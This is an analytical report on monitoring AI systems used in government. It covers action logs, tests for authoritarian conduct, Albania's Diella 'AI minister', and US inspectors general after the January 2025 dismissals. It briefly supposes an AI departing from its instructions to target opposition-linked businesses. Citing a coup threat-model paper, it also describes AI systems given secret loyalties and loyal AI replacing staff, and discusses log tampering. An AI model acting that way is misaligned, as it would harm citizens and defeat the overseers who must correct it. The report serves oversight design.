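# Who should monitor the conduct of AI systems in government

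## What there is to monitor, and what a monitoring body does

Governments use AI systems to rank tax returns for audit, check benefit claims, match faces in a crowd and draft papers for officials to sign. Monitoring these systems means keeping a record of what they do and having somebody judge that record. People usually worry about errors, such as a wrong refusal, a biased score or a system that breaks down. Another worry is that a government can use these systems much as an authoritarian ruler uses a loyal police force or tax office, to keep its leaders in power and disable whatever might remove them. Inspectors general, ombudsmen, legislative committees, courts and auditors already watch human officials for such conduct, some better than others. They may be able to watch software too, or newer bodies may have to do it, such as private reviewers or AI systems that read the records of other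 AI systems. Which monitors are suitable depends first on what there is to watch.

### The governing AI and its log

A governing AI is an AI system that makes, prepares or carries out government decisions. Preparing decisions is included because if a caseworker accepts the software's recommendation 99 times in 100, the software is in effect deciding claimants' cases. The principal is the person or office whose instructions the governing AI follows, such as a minister.

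The principal is easily confused with the other people involved with an AI system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developers, who build a system, from the deployer, who runs it, and the user, who gives it instructions. In a welfare ministry, a company might develop the system, a state computing centre might deploy it and four hundred caseworkers might use it. The principal could instead be the minister who set the score above which a claim counts as suspicious.

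An action log is the time-ordered record of a governing AI's instructions, inputs, tool calls, decisions and effects. Chan and colleagues describe something a little narrower, an activity log, which records certain inputs and outputs of an AI agent (a system that pursues goals and acts in the world with little human supervision) and sometimes changes to the agent itself. For somebody looking for political abuse, a useful entry would hold:

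- the time and a running number, so that a missing entry leaves a gap;
- the exact version of the model and its settings and, where another AI agent started this one, which agent;
- the instruction, who issued it, and the legal power they relied on;
- the inputs, e.g. the application form, database records and messages from other systems;
- each tool call, meaning each request to outside software such as a payments register, together with the reply;
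- the decision, the rule behind it and the reasons the AI wrote down;
- the official who approved it, if any, how long they had the file open and what they changed;
- the effect (a payment stopped, a permit refused) and any later appeal or reversal.

The entries on legal power and human approval come more from administrative law than from computer science, and a judge would probably look at them first.

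More detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and expose more private information. Chan and colleagues therefore propose matching the level of detail to the risk, up to a full record where the stakes are high. They also point out that some harms surface only after an agent has stopped running, so its log may have to be kept long afterwards. The owners of outside tools can keep their own logs in addition to the deployer's. A payments office that did so would have a record of a transaction even if it was missing from the ministry's log.

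Even a complete log of an AI system's activity can miss what caused a decision. The reasons the AI writes down may not be the ones that produced it. If a minister telephones the engineer who changes the settings, the log will show the new setting but not the call. A developer can also train a preference into the model before logging begins.

### Turning signs of backsliding into questions

Political scientists have spent years working out how to tell when an elected government is turning authoritarian. The largest effort is the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. About half the indicators in V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset* come from official documents such as constitutions. The rest concern political practice. For these, typically five experts rate each country, and a statistical model tries to correct for differences between raters. V-Dem's *Download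 the data* (2026) offers expert ratings on 273 indicators, several of which directly concern how a state uses its institutions. V-Dem builds its index of judicial constraints on the executive from ratings of whether the executive respects the constitution and complies with the high court and the judiciary generally, and of how independent the high and lower courts are. A parallel index for the legislature covers, among other things, whether legislators question officials and investigate the executive in practice.

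Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt offered a shorter test in *How Democracies Die* (2018). Their table of *Four key indicators of authoritarian behavior* starts with rejection of, or weak commitment to, democratic rules, which it breaks into questions such as whether a politician suggests cancelling elections, banning certain organisations or restricting basic rights. The other indicators are denying that opponents are legitimate, tolerating violence, and being willing to curb civil liberties or the media. The Durango Herald reported that Levitsky and Ziblatt consider a politician who meets even one of the four a cause for concern.

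Neither tool fits a governing AI as it stands. V-Dem's experts rate a whole country, and Levitsky and Ziblatt wanted to help voters size up a candidate. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, come closer, because they treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that can turn up under any kind of regime. They compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing tasks in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and they looked for six characteristics, among them the erosion of accountability and "symbolic safeguards", i.e. accountability procedures without real enforcement. (They had to rely on public information about systems that are often secret, so their account has holes, as they acknowledge.)

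Authoritarian-conduct criteria are explicit tests, adapted from work like this, of whether conduct entrenches power or disables checks on it. An investigator could try to apply the following five to an action log.

- Does the AI enforce the law more heavily against the government's opponents? The indicators that Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025), in *V-Dem Codebook v15*, list include impartial public administration and access to public services, state jobs and state business by political group. In a log the investigator would compare rates of inspection, refusal and penalty among people in similar circumstances.
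- Does the AI's conduct change when a court says it must? The log gives the date on which a ruling reached the settings and the number of later decisions under the forbidden rule. A craftier evasion would be a new rule, under a new name, that refuses nearly the same people.
- Does anybody use the AI to keep material from a legislature or an auditor? Late replies and withheld files would be the thing to count, request by request.
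- Has anybody instructed the AI to act against an election, a party or journalists? This comes almost straight from Levitsky and Ziblatt, with the instruction field taking the place of the campaign speech.
- Do human approvals ever alter a decision? If officials approve 40,000 refusals in a row at four seconds each, the approval is a symbolic safeguard in the sense of Sania and colleagues.

One entry could settle the question about elections and journalists. An instruction to compile a list of a reporter's contacts would need a very good explanation, however well the AI behaved in the other 10 million entries. The other questions are mostly about rates, because a single decision that ignores a court ruling may be due to a slow software update, and a single four-second approval may be an easy case.

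An example with invented figures shows how unequal enforcement can be hard to detect from individual cases. Suppose an AI selects 2 per cent of businesses for tax inspection each year. A baker who gives money to the opposition is selected, asks for her file and sees nothing wrong with it, because her return did contain a discrepancy. Her party collects the cases of 50 donors and finds 2 inspections where it expected 1. Chance alone would produce 2 or more about a quarter of the time. An auditor with the whole log can check all 1,000 donors. She finds 40 inspections where she expected 20, though there may be nothing wrong with any of the 40 files. Chance alone would produce 40 or more less than once in ten thousand tries.

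The auditor still has no proof of persecution. The party's donors may come from trades that handle a lot of cash and make a lot of mistakes, so she has to compare donors who are bakers with other bakers. She also has to know who the donors are, information that the AI should not have and the log should not contain. By linking donors' names to the log, she creates a register of the opposition, which an authoritarian ruler would want. Chan and colleagues suggest grading access to reduce such risks. A reader might get summary statistics, or records without names, and obtain identities only after showing a compelling need or getting approval from an outside adjudicator.

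They use "diffuse" for harms that are hard to observe in any one case and clearest across many. Their example is a hiring agent whose bias is visible only when someone looks at many companies together. Such harms are also why real-time monitoring cannot replace a log. A filter that checks each action as it happens can catch the breach of a clear rule, such as access to a forbidden database, without storing anything. But it has to decide at once, and in the baker's case there was nothing to catch at the time.

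### The AI or its principal

If the auditor rules out the innocent explanations, the AI may have departed from its instructions. For example, the minister may have asked for more revenue, and the AI may have targeted businesses with opposition ties because it found that they settle faster. Or the AI may have done exactly what the minister wanted. Both cases could produce the same pattern of decisions, but they need different remedies because the problem lies with the AI in the first case and with the minister in the second.

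*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the most extreme danger from the principal. Nobody seizes a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey and officials to process the orders, and some of these people refuse, stall or talk to the press. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do their work instead. The paper identifies three things that would make a seizure of power easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law or the institution. Somebody with access to a system's development could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain during government or military use without the operators knowing. And a small group could have exclusive use of capabilities in weapons development, strategy or cyber attack that nobody else could match. The paper proposes rules against AI assistance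 with coups, audits for secret loyalties, stronger oversight by the legislature as well as the executive, and access to powerful AI for several independent parties.

This analysis covers what could happen with systems more capable than the ones that sort benefit claims, and it gives no example of such a coup. The mechanism also works at a smaller scale. A tax office that replaces 500 inspectors with a governing AI loses 500 people who might have asked why so many bakers were on the list. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7 Fall2025* (2025), a guide to coding events in the erosion of democracy, has a category for checks on central power by the civil service, next to checks by courts and legislatures, and those civil service checks need civil servants. Human staff are an unreliable check. Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by the users of AI systems can nullify human oversight,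 under democratic and autocratic governments alike. Still, some staff sometimes object, and an office that replaces them all loses those objections.

A monitoring body that answers to the minister who uses an AI system can help guard against danger from the AI. The minister does not want software that disobeys, and so has good reason to pay people to catch it and to act on what they find. When the danger comes from the minister, those incentives are reversed. The monitors would be reporting the minister's orders to the person who gave them, who can stop the inquiry.

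Worse, a diligent monitor that applies the wrong criteria could make the AI a better tool for its principal. If the AI refuses an order to cross-check tax files against a list of party donors, the refusal is a good sign under the authoritarian-conduct criteria. But an internal team whose task is to find departures from instructions would treat it as a malfunction and report it so that the developer could remove it.

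Governments have many layers, so whether a monitoring body "answers to the principal" depends on who the principal is in a given case. A unit under the finance minister may do well at catching a district tax chief who uses the AI against a rival, but it is no use against the minister. A body's usefulness depends on whether the person it is examining has power over it.

### Holding, reading, judging, acting

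People who call for "oversight" of AI tend to treat four jobs as one: holding the log, reading it, judging what it contains and acting on that judgment. One institution rarely does all four well, and each can fail independently of the others.

A custodian is anyone who holds a copy of the log or of its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the log. A custodian needs storage and the ability to keep operating for a long time, but it does not need to understand what it stores. Several custodians who do not answer to one another can make it hard to alter the log unnoticed, using methods described later with the cases on tamper-evident logs.

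Reading means searching the entries for breaches and patterns. It takes technical skill and a lot of patience, or else an AI monitor, which is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions and flags suspected violations. Deciding whether a violation occurred is a separate task. In the baker's case, the reader can report that donors are inspected at twice the expected rate. Someone with legal authority and some standing with the public must then hear the tax office's explanation and decide whether the difference is lawful.

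Acting means doing anything that changes the situation, such as suspending the AI, quashing its decisions, ordering compensation, cutting a budget or removing a minister. Publication also counts, and it is the only action some bodies can take.

Giving all four jobs to a single strong agency would be simpler, but a government that captured it would control all the monitoring. Capture is the process by which a monitoring body comes to serve those it monitors, through dismissal, appointment, budget, control of information or shared interest. The agency would also be dangerous in itself, because it would hold a record of the state's dealings with every citizen and could switch off public services. Splitting the jobs makes capture harder, but each body may wait for the next to act, so that the custodian keeps the records and the reader flags a problem but nobody follows it up. Sania and colleagues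 found a version of both faults in the AI systems they compared. Centralised systems under executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often faced no formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so thinly that accountability was lost.

### Patrols, alarms and one-off approvals

A monitoring body can find the entries worth reading in two ways, known in political science as "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. The terms come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a reply to critics who said the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that these critics were looking for only one kind of oversight, the police patrol, in which legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to look for violations. In fire alarm oversight, legislators set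 up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms. A patrol spends most of its time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and still misses violations outside the sample, while an alarm leaves the searching to the people who have been hurt, at their own expense.

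*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute among scholars about delegation. Some think expert officials can systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others assume oversight is enough to prevent this. The dispute matters more when an AI governs, because the AI's operators know far more about it than any legislator does.

It also changes how alarms and patrols compare. An alarm depends on a victim who knows that something is wrong. The baker doesn't, because she knows about her own inspection but not about the inspections that other bakers escaped. Somebody has to patrol to find patterns across thousands of decisions. Patrols may have become much cheaper, since software can go through every entry, whereas a congressional aide could sample only a few dozen files. Whether software does this reliably is a question for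 experiments, which this report covers later. Alarms still have the large advantage that anybody can pull them, so a government has to silence a great many people to stop them, whereas a patrol may be a single office with a single head.

In practice, government offices seem to do little of either once an AI system is running. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature on public administration and interviewed six German officials from different agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how existing arrangements would cope with AI agents. The officials described an approval process in which units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility examine a project, and can veto it, when something triggers their involvement, such as a new kind of data or a move from prototype to the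 next stage. Once the project is approved or the system is in service, the organisations generally don't treat oversight as a continuing task. Solid procedures existed mostly where a statute required them. Few of the organisations had logging rules specific to AI, and only one interviewee could point to an AI governance body with formal authority.

The officials described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Some said that teams trimmed their projects in advance to avoid conflict. Those who had worked in mixed steering groups, with compliance staff inside the project, said things went better.

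Six interviews is a small sample, and all six officials came from a certificate course on AI that the lead author coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. The authors warn against applying the results directly to other countries. But the central point does not depend on the sample. An approval is a judgment about a system as it stood on a certain day, and an agent produces thousands of events after that. If the data protection unit had approved the tax AI in January, that approval would not show which bakers the AI picked in June.

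Schmitz and colleagues conclude that oversight has to be continuous and that much of it has to move into the departments that use the agents, because constant communication with a separate unit would be too burdensome. They would keep some central oversight and occasional audits. This looks right for catching an AI that departs from its instructions, because caseworkers see the odd results first. It is the wrong arrangement for the danger from the principal, because the people doing the daily monitoring would work for the minister. The paper asks how to run agents responsibly and does not consider an abusive minister. A state that takes both dangers seriously would need continuous monitoring inside the department and somebody outside it with access to the same log.

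### What to ask of each body

Whether an institution can serve as a monitor depends on fairly mundane facts about its position, and the same kinds of facts matter for an ombudsman, a court or an AI monitor.

- Who appoints its head, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, and who sets the budget? If the answer each time is the principal, the body can deal with a disobedient AI and little else.
- What can it see? A right to request documents about named cases would have shown the auditor 40 orderly files. She needed the whole log, and the power to combine it with other data.
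- What can it order? Some bodies can halt a system or annul its decisions, others can only recommend or publish, and a recommendation depends on somebody else's willingness to follow it.
- Who controls its information? A body may have secure tenure, a generous budget and wide powers, and still learn only what the ministry chooses to send.

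## Albania's AI minister and the bodies that could review its decisions

In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania gave an AI system, Diella, a place in his cabinet, which no government had done before. Rama said it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", AP reported. Tenders matter for the authoritarian-conduct criteria because a ruler who chooses which companies get state money can reward friends with it and deny it to opponents. Albania has most of the bodies that might check such a system, and one of them, a special prosecutor, has spent the past year investigating the agency that runs Diella.

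### What Diella decides

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians apply for most state services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, built Diella with Microsoft. Microsoft supplied OpenAI language models through its Azure cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that steer Diella's answers. By September 2025 the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. The portal's existing software still generated those documents, so the seal doesn't mean that Diella decided who was entitled to them.

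Rama said that the job of choosing tender winners would move "step-by-step" from the ministries to artificial intelligence, according to Brussels Signal (2025). However, the government's own page on Diella does not mention tenders. It gives Diella the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and a mission of improving access to services, digitising documents and bringing AI into critical sectors.

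More than a year later the procurement system was still at the planning stage. In May 2026 Rama said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them without objections, and that the government was ready to start building (*Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, on the Albanian news site Albeu). Six months later he presented a new model of centralised procurement and said that work on the system was beginning (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). AI is supposed to analyse risk and prepare documents, while Diella keeps a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to gather papers. Rama has also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will join Diella and work on a range of procurement processes (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

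Diella's demonstrated work by then was helping people with forms. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* describes 19 services on e-Albania that a citizen can request by voice command. Reporting up to November 2026 names no tender that Diella has awarded. The student journal MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that an AKSHI official had said early on that procurement would not be left to Diella alone.

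For tenders, then, Diella is a governing AI only on paper. Its planned role is smaller than the one Rama first announced, but it could still have a large effect on who wins, because the official who signs the award may well reject a bidder that software rates as high risk without looking further.

### Who controls it

Tirana Times (2025) reported that Article 3 of the presidential decree appointing Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. According to a later Tirana Times report, AKSHI, which built and operates Diella, is an office under the prime minister's authority. The government does not appear to have published any rule on who keeps Diella's action logs. AKSHI is the obvious candidate, since the system runs on its platform. In that case, the office that built and operates Diella would also keep its logs, and would answer to Rama, who is responsible for the system.

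Microsoft might hold a partial second record, because requests to the OpenAI models pass through Azure. The contract and settings would determine how much Microsoft keeps and for how long. The record would cover the model's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily what an official did with the outputs.

Two changes of personnel show how much authority Rama has over these offices. AKSHI's director lost her post in February 2026, two months after prosecutors put her under house arrest. JavaNews' *Mirlinda Karçanaj jep dorëheqjen nga posti i drejtoreshës së AKSHI-t* reports that her successor, Igli Tafa, had run the national cyber security authority since October 2022. Rama introduced him in person, and Tafa told the staff that they could carry the prime minister's vision further, according to JavaNews' *AKSHI do bëjë maksimumin*. Replacing a director who is under arrest is not suspicious in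 itself, but an outsider might have asked the cyber security authority to vouch for AKSHI's records, and that authority's former head would now be the one handing them over.

The second change concerns the Centralised Purchasing Operator, the state body that has taken over tenders from the ministries. Rama said in May that ministers no longer had anything to do with tenders. In October the operator's head, Jonaid Myzyri, was among 20 heads of state bodies who resigned on Rama's orders, according to Radio Nacional's *Valë dorëheqjesh në administratën shtetërore, largohen 20 drejtues pas urdhërit të Ramës*. Centralisation gives a briber fewer ministers to approach, but it also leaves fewer people who could refuse an improper request from the top of government, and the prime minister can order the operator's head to resign.

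### The argument over digital records

Rama's best-known argument for Diella is that it never sleeps, needs no pay and has no personal interests. The better argument is that software can limit officials' discretion by applying the same criteria to every bid and recording each step, whereas an official can arrange to favour a cousin's firm in a conversation that leaves no trace. Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London, quoted by MIR Online, considered Diella "worth exploring" if it could serve as a mechanism against corruption. Rama has also shifted on openness, saying in November 2026 that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and losing bidders could check every page by hand.

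This would be a real improvement over a tender decided in private. But a losing bidder who reads the records of one tender, like the baker with her tax file, sees only one case and could not tell whether companies close to the governing party win more often than their bids deserve. Records also do little about criteria that somebody wrote to fit one company. Prosecutors suspect AKSHI's former managers of favouring companies through unlawfully set criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. If software applied such criteria without bias, its records would show nothing wrong even though the tender was rigged.

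The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional". Gazment Bardhi, who leads its members in parliament, described Diella as a façade for the government's thefts. The constitutional objection is that only somebody eligible for election to parliament can become a minister, and software isn't eligible. This also matters in practice because members of parliament can question a minister or vote one out, and prosecutors can charge one, but they can't do any of this to Diella. They would have to hold Rama accountable instead.

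When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their desks until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The Socialist majority then voted the government in. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella was an act of political distraction, because the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. He was more worried that Albanians were being told they no longer needed parliament to control the government, because "pure intelligence" could do it all.

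### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 the special prosecutor's office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, took action against eight people over tenders at AKSHI. It put the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. The investigation covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the agency's managers chose winners in advance and inflated prices to benefit two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

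French authorities arrested Beqiri in July 2026, and Albanian police caught Agasi in August after months of searching. Agasi denies the charges through his lawyer, according to the Greek outlet Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026). By mid-August prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. In September a court suspended Vlora Hyseni, the head of the state intelligence service, and put her under house arrest on suspicion of helping an offender and disclosing secrets. By November Karçanaj was required to report to SPAK. The allegations remain unproven.

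Still, we can learn a good deal from the case about an independent prosecutor as a monitoring body. A council of prosecutors and lay members appoints SPAK's prosecutors, so Rama cannot order them to resign as he did the agency heads. They have pursued people close to him. In October 2025 they indicted Belinda Balluku while she was deputy prime minister, which made her the highest-ranking sitting official under investigation, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). A year later they notified her of final charges covering 15 alleged episodes, nine of them about tenders, according to Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges!* (2026). Hoxhaj said the government had not interfered in the AKSHI case either, in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to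 talk about Balluku's arrest*.

SPAK also has the strongest means of obtaining a log. Albanian criminal procedure lets prosecutors have computer data seized without a specific rule about AI. But they must suspect a crime, and much of what the authoritarian-conduct criteria cover may not be criminal. A risk score that marks down firms owned by critics of the government could be lawful on its face, or it might be impossible to prove who intended that effect.

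The other weakness is that SPAK acted after the tenders, when the money had gone, and has since had to pursue assets. A court approved seizures worth more than 40 million euros, but an appeals court later overturned part of them. If Diella had run those tenders, SPAK would have had to get the logs from AKSHI. AKSHI's managers were the suspects, and they would have had months or years to alter the logs.

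### Complaints, audits and questions in parliament

Most of the other Albanian bodies have general powers to obtain documents, but lawmakers wrote those powers for paper files and ordinary databases. No published rule appears to give any of the bodies a regular copy of Diella's logs, so each would have to know what to ask for and rely on AKSHI to supply it.

The Public Procurement Commission hears appeals from bidders. It can call for a tender's file and overturn a decision. A timely complaint normally holds up the award, so the commission is the only one of these bodies that routinely steps in before the contract is signed. It depends on somebody complaining, which makes it a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. According to Tirana Times, SPAK says that the suspects in the AKSHI case used intimidation and violence to make competitors withdraw appeals, including some that could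 have changed the ranking of bids. Prosecutors suspect that one technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death over his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

A tender has perhaps four or five bidders, few enough to intimidate one by one. AKSHI also ran some of the suspect contracts as state secrets, and companies cannot challenge a tender they don't know about. An AI system would not help with intimidation or secrecy unless somebody outside AKSHI read the system's log without waiting for a complaint.

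Like the commission, the administrative courts depend on someone bringing a complaint. A bidder who loses before the commission can go to court, and judges can require an authority to produce evidence, which could include a log. The best-known lawsuit about Diella so far concerns its avatar, not its decisions. The actor Anila Bisha alleges that the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, which the government denies.

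The state audit office, the High State Control, can audit AKSHI's spending on its own initiative. It can ask for the agency's documents and data, and it could compare thousands of awards. This makes it the most obvious body to review Diella's logs, at least in theory. It can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but it can't cancel a tender. Parliament appoints and can dismiss its head on a proposal from the president.

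The constitution gives the People's Advocate, Albania's ombudsman, an unusually broad right to information. Public bodies must hand over all the documents it requests, but its findings are only recommendations. The office is better suited to helping a pensioner whom e-Albania has wrongly refused a certificate than a construction firm that has lost a tender. Given what Diella currently does, the pensioner's case is also more likely. Electing the People's Advocate takes three-fifths of parliament, or 84 votes. The Socialists have 83 seats, so they need one vote from outside the party.

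Parliament can question Rama about Diella, and a quarter of its 140 members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The opposition has enough seats to do this, but the governing majority could probably still outvote it on the committee's conclusions, which do not bind the courts. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes Rama's October 2025 announcement of 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. If the assistants work as planned, these members will get notes and advice from software controlled by the government they ought to be questioning about its AI.

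European law might eventually fill part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not yet bind Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes welfare benefits and policing but does not mention public tenders, so membership alone might not require anyone to log Diella's work on them. MIR Online overstates the list's scope when it says that the Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk.

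Albania could add a second custodian of the records now, without waiting for the EU, and at little cost because the procurement system has not yet been built. AKSHI's software could send each entry, or its cryptographic fingerprint, to the High State Control as the entry is made. The 450 pages of specifications may already provide for something similar. Rama has publicly promised that anyone with concerns can check the process by hand, but that promise doesn't specify who will keep the record they check.

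## Inspectors general: the United States after the dismissals of January 2025

Albania would need a new rule to guarantee anyone outside AKSHI access to Diella's logs. In the United States, a 1978 law already gives inspectors general, who work inside each large federal department, the right to read almost everything their department holds, which would include the action log of a governing AI. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, and the following year and a half provides unusually good evidence of how such monitors fare when the president turns against them.

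### Inside the department, reporting to two masters

Congress passed the Inspector General Act after Watergate, when few people trusted the executive branch to investigate itself. One of the Act's aims is to "prevent and detect waste, fraud, and abuse" (quoted in Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, *Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts more than 70 federal inspectors general. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, and by law should choose them only for their integrity and ability.

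An inspector general works inside a department under the general supervision of its head, who normally may not stop an inquiry or dictate its conclusions. Auditors examine programmes on their own initiative, which is a "police patrol" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. Investigators look into individuals, often after a tip to the office's hotline, which is a "fire alarm". The office can subpoena documents from companies and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

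Inspectors general can't order a department to change anything. Their audits end in recommendations, and the department must respond to each finding but can disagree. Inspectors can also put pressure on the department through Congress, but their reports go there through the head of the department, who may be embarrassed by them. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) describes the process for the reports that each office writes twice a year. The head has 30 days to send the report to Congress and another 60 to publish it, and may not edit it. For especially serious problems, the inspector writes a letter that the head must pass on to Congress within seven days.

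This arrangement would suit a governing AI that departs from its instructions, since the agency head would want to know. If the head had ordered the misconduct, the inspector general would have to rely on Congress and might be dismissed before writing the report.

### The dispute over "all records"

The 1978 Act gave inspectors access to "all records" of their department. This seemed clear until 2010, when the FBI began to withhold certain files from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws restricted who could see them. In 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel, the unit of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed, concluding that the laws protecting wiretap, grand jury and consumer credit information could override the inspector's right of access in some inquiries. The department could therefore decide which of its own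 records the inspector investigating it could see.

Congress reversed most of this in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. An inspector general now has access to agency records despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. Grand jury material stayed under separate rules.

The dispute matters for AI because an action log is full of information that other laws protect, such as tax returns, medical records and messages the police have intercepted. Under the 2015 reading, a department could have reviewed the log entry by entry and removed anything a privacy law covered. Under the 2016 Act, the inspector can ask for the whole log, which the auditor in the baker's case needed.

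The heads of the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, and of a few other bodies, can still halt an inspector general's inquiry if it would require access to sensitive matters such as intelligence, military plans or undercover operations. Congress must then receive notice. It is reasonable to keep these matters secret, but the same departments run the armed forces, the federal police, the border and the tax system, where an obedient AI would be most useful to a ruler.

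An inspector general's right of access also depends on the department's willingness to honour it. The inspector general for Homeland Security told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work and had revoked or denied its access to at least eight databases, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The inspector has no obvious way to force the department to restore access. Suing one's own department is hardly practical, and complaining to Congress achieves little if the majority there supports the president.

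### What inspectors have found about AI

Several of these offices looked at their departments' AI in 2026. The inspector general of the Department of Agriculture found that 73 of 82 AI uses lacked authorization. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that two of five high-impact uses lacked impact assessments. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned that the department had no formal process for tracking the risks that its clinicians' chat tools pose to patients.

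These findings are useful, because a department that doesn't know which AI systems it has approved can hardly know what they do. But they are mainly about paperwork. An approved system would have counted among the Department of Agriculture's nine good cases even if it refused loans to farmers in opposition districts, and a harmless transcription tool would have counted among the 73 bad ones if nobody had signed it off. The VA warning comes closest to addressing conduct, since it concerns what might happen to patients, but there too the inspector found that a procedure was missing.

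The main rules the offices were measuring against are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It treats an AI use as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights, monitor it in service, train the staff who operate it, keep a human able to intervene, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They are supposed to stop using a high-impact system that falls short, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

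An agency that did all this conscientiously would catch many errors. But the memorandum contains no specific test of whether an AI treats the president's opponents worse than his supporters, and it does not cover national security systems. OMB also works for the president and can rewrite the memorandum without asking Congress, so the simplest way for a future president to stop inspectors from asking about human oversight would be to have OMB delete the requirement.

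Inspectors general can examine conduct. In 2013 the tax inspector general reported that IRS staff had picked out applications for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny by looking for names such as "Tea Party", the conservative movement. A second report in 2017 found that the IRS had also used terms associated with left-leaning groups. The first audit followed complaints to members of Congress. The auditors reviewed the case files and the selection criteria, some of which were in a spreadsheet that staff shared.

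Reading an action log for unequal enforcement would be similar work. The spreadsheet corresponds to the instruction field, and the case files to the decisions. A similar audit of the IRS's AI would examine whom each of the five high-impact uses selected. It would need more time, more data and better statisticians than checking whether a form exists, as well as an inspector willing to report the findings.

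### The dismissals of 24 January 2025

The White House personnel office told the inspectors in a two-sentence email that they had lost their jobs, citing "changing priorities". According to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that eight of them filed in February, their departments then cut off their email accounts, took their computers and phones, and barred them from their buildings. The eight had overseen agencies with more than 5 trillion dollars in annual spending and about 80 per cent of the federal workforce. Any copy of a log that they had kept on the departments' systems would have stayed there for their successors.

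Before 2025, every new president since 1989 had left the inspectors general in place, including Trump in 2017. Trump removed several later in his first term, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by amending the Inspector General Act. According to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025), the amended Act requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The president can still remove an inspector for almost any reason, not only misconduct, but Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the rationale before the dismissals of January 2025.

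Judge Ana Reyes in Washington heard the lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general*, she refused an emergency order within two days, at a ten-minute hearing in which she threatened the plaintiffs with sanctions if they didn't withdraw the request. In September 2025 she ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate anyone.

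The judge declined to reinstate the inspectors because a court grants an injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, and they had lost only 30 days of work. If she reinstated them, the president could send Congress his notice and reasons and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes her description of the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She also observed that the offices were still running under acting heads.

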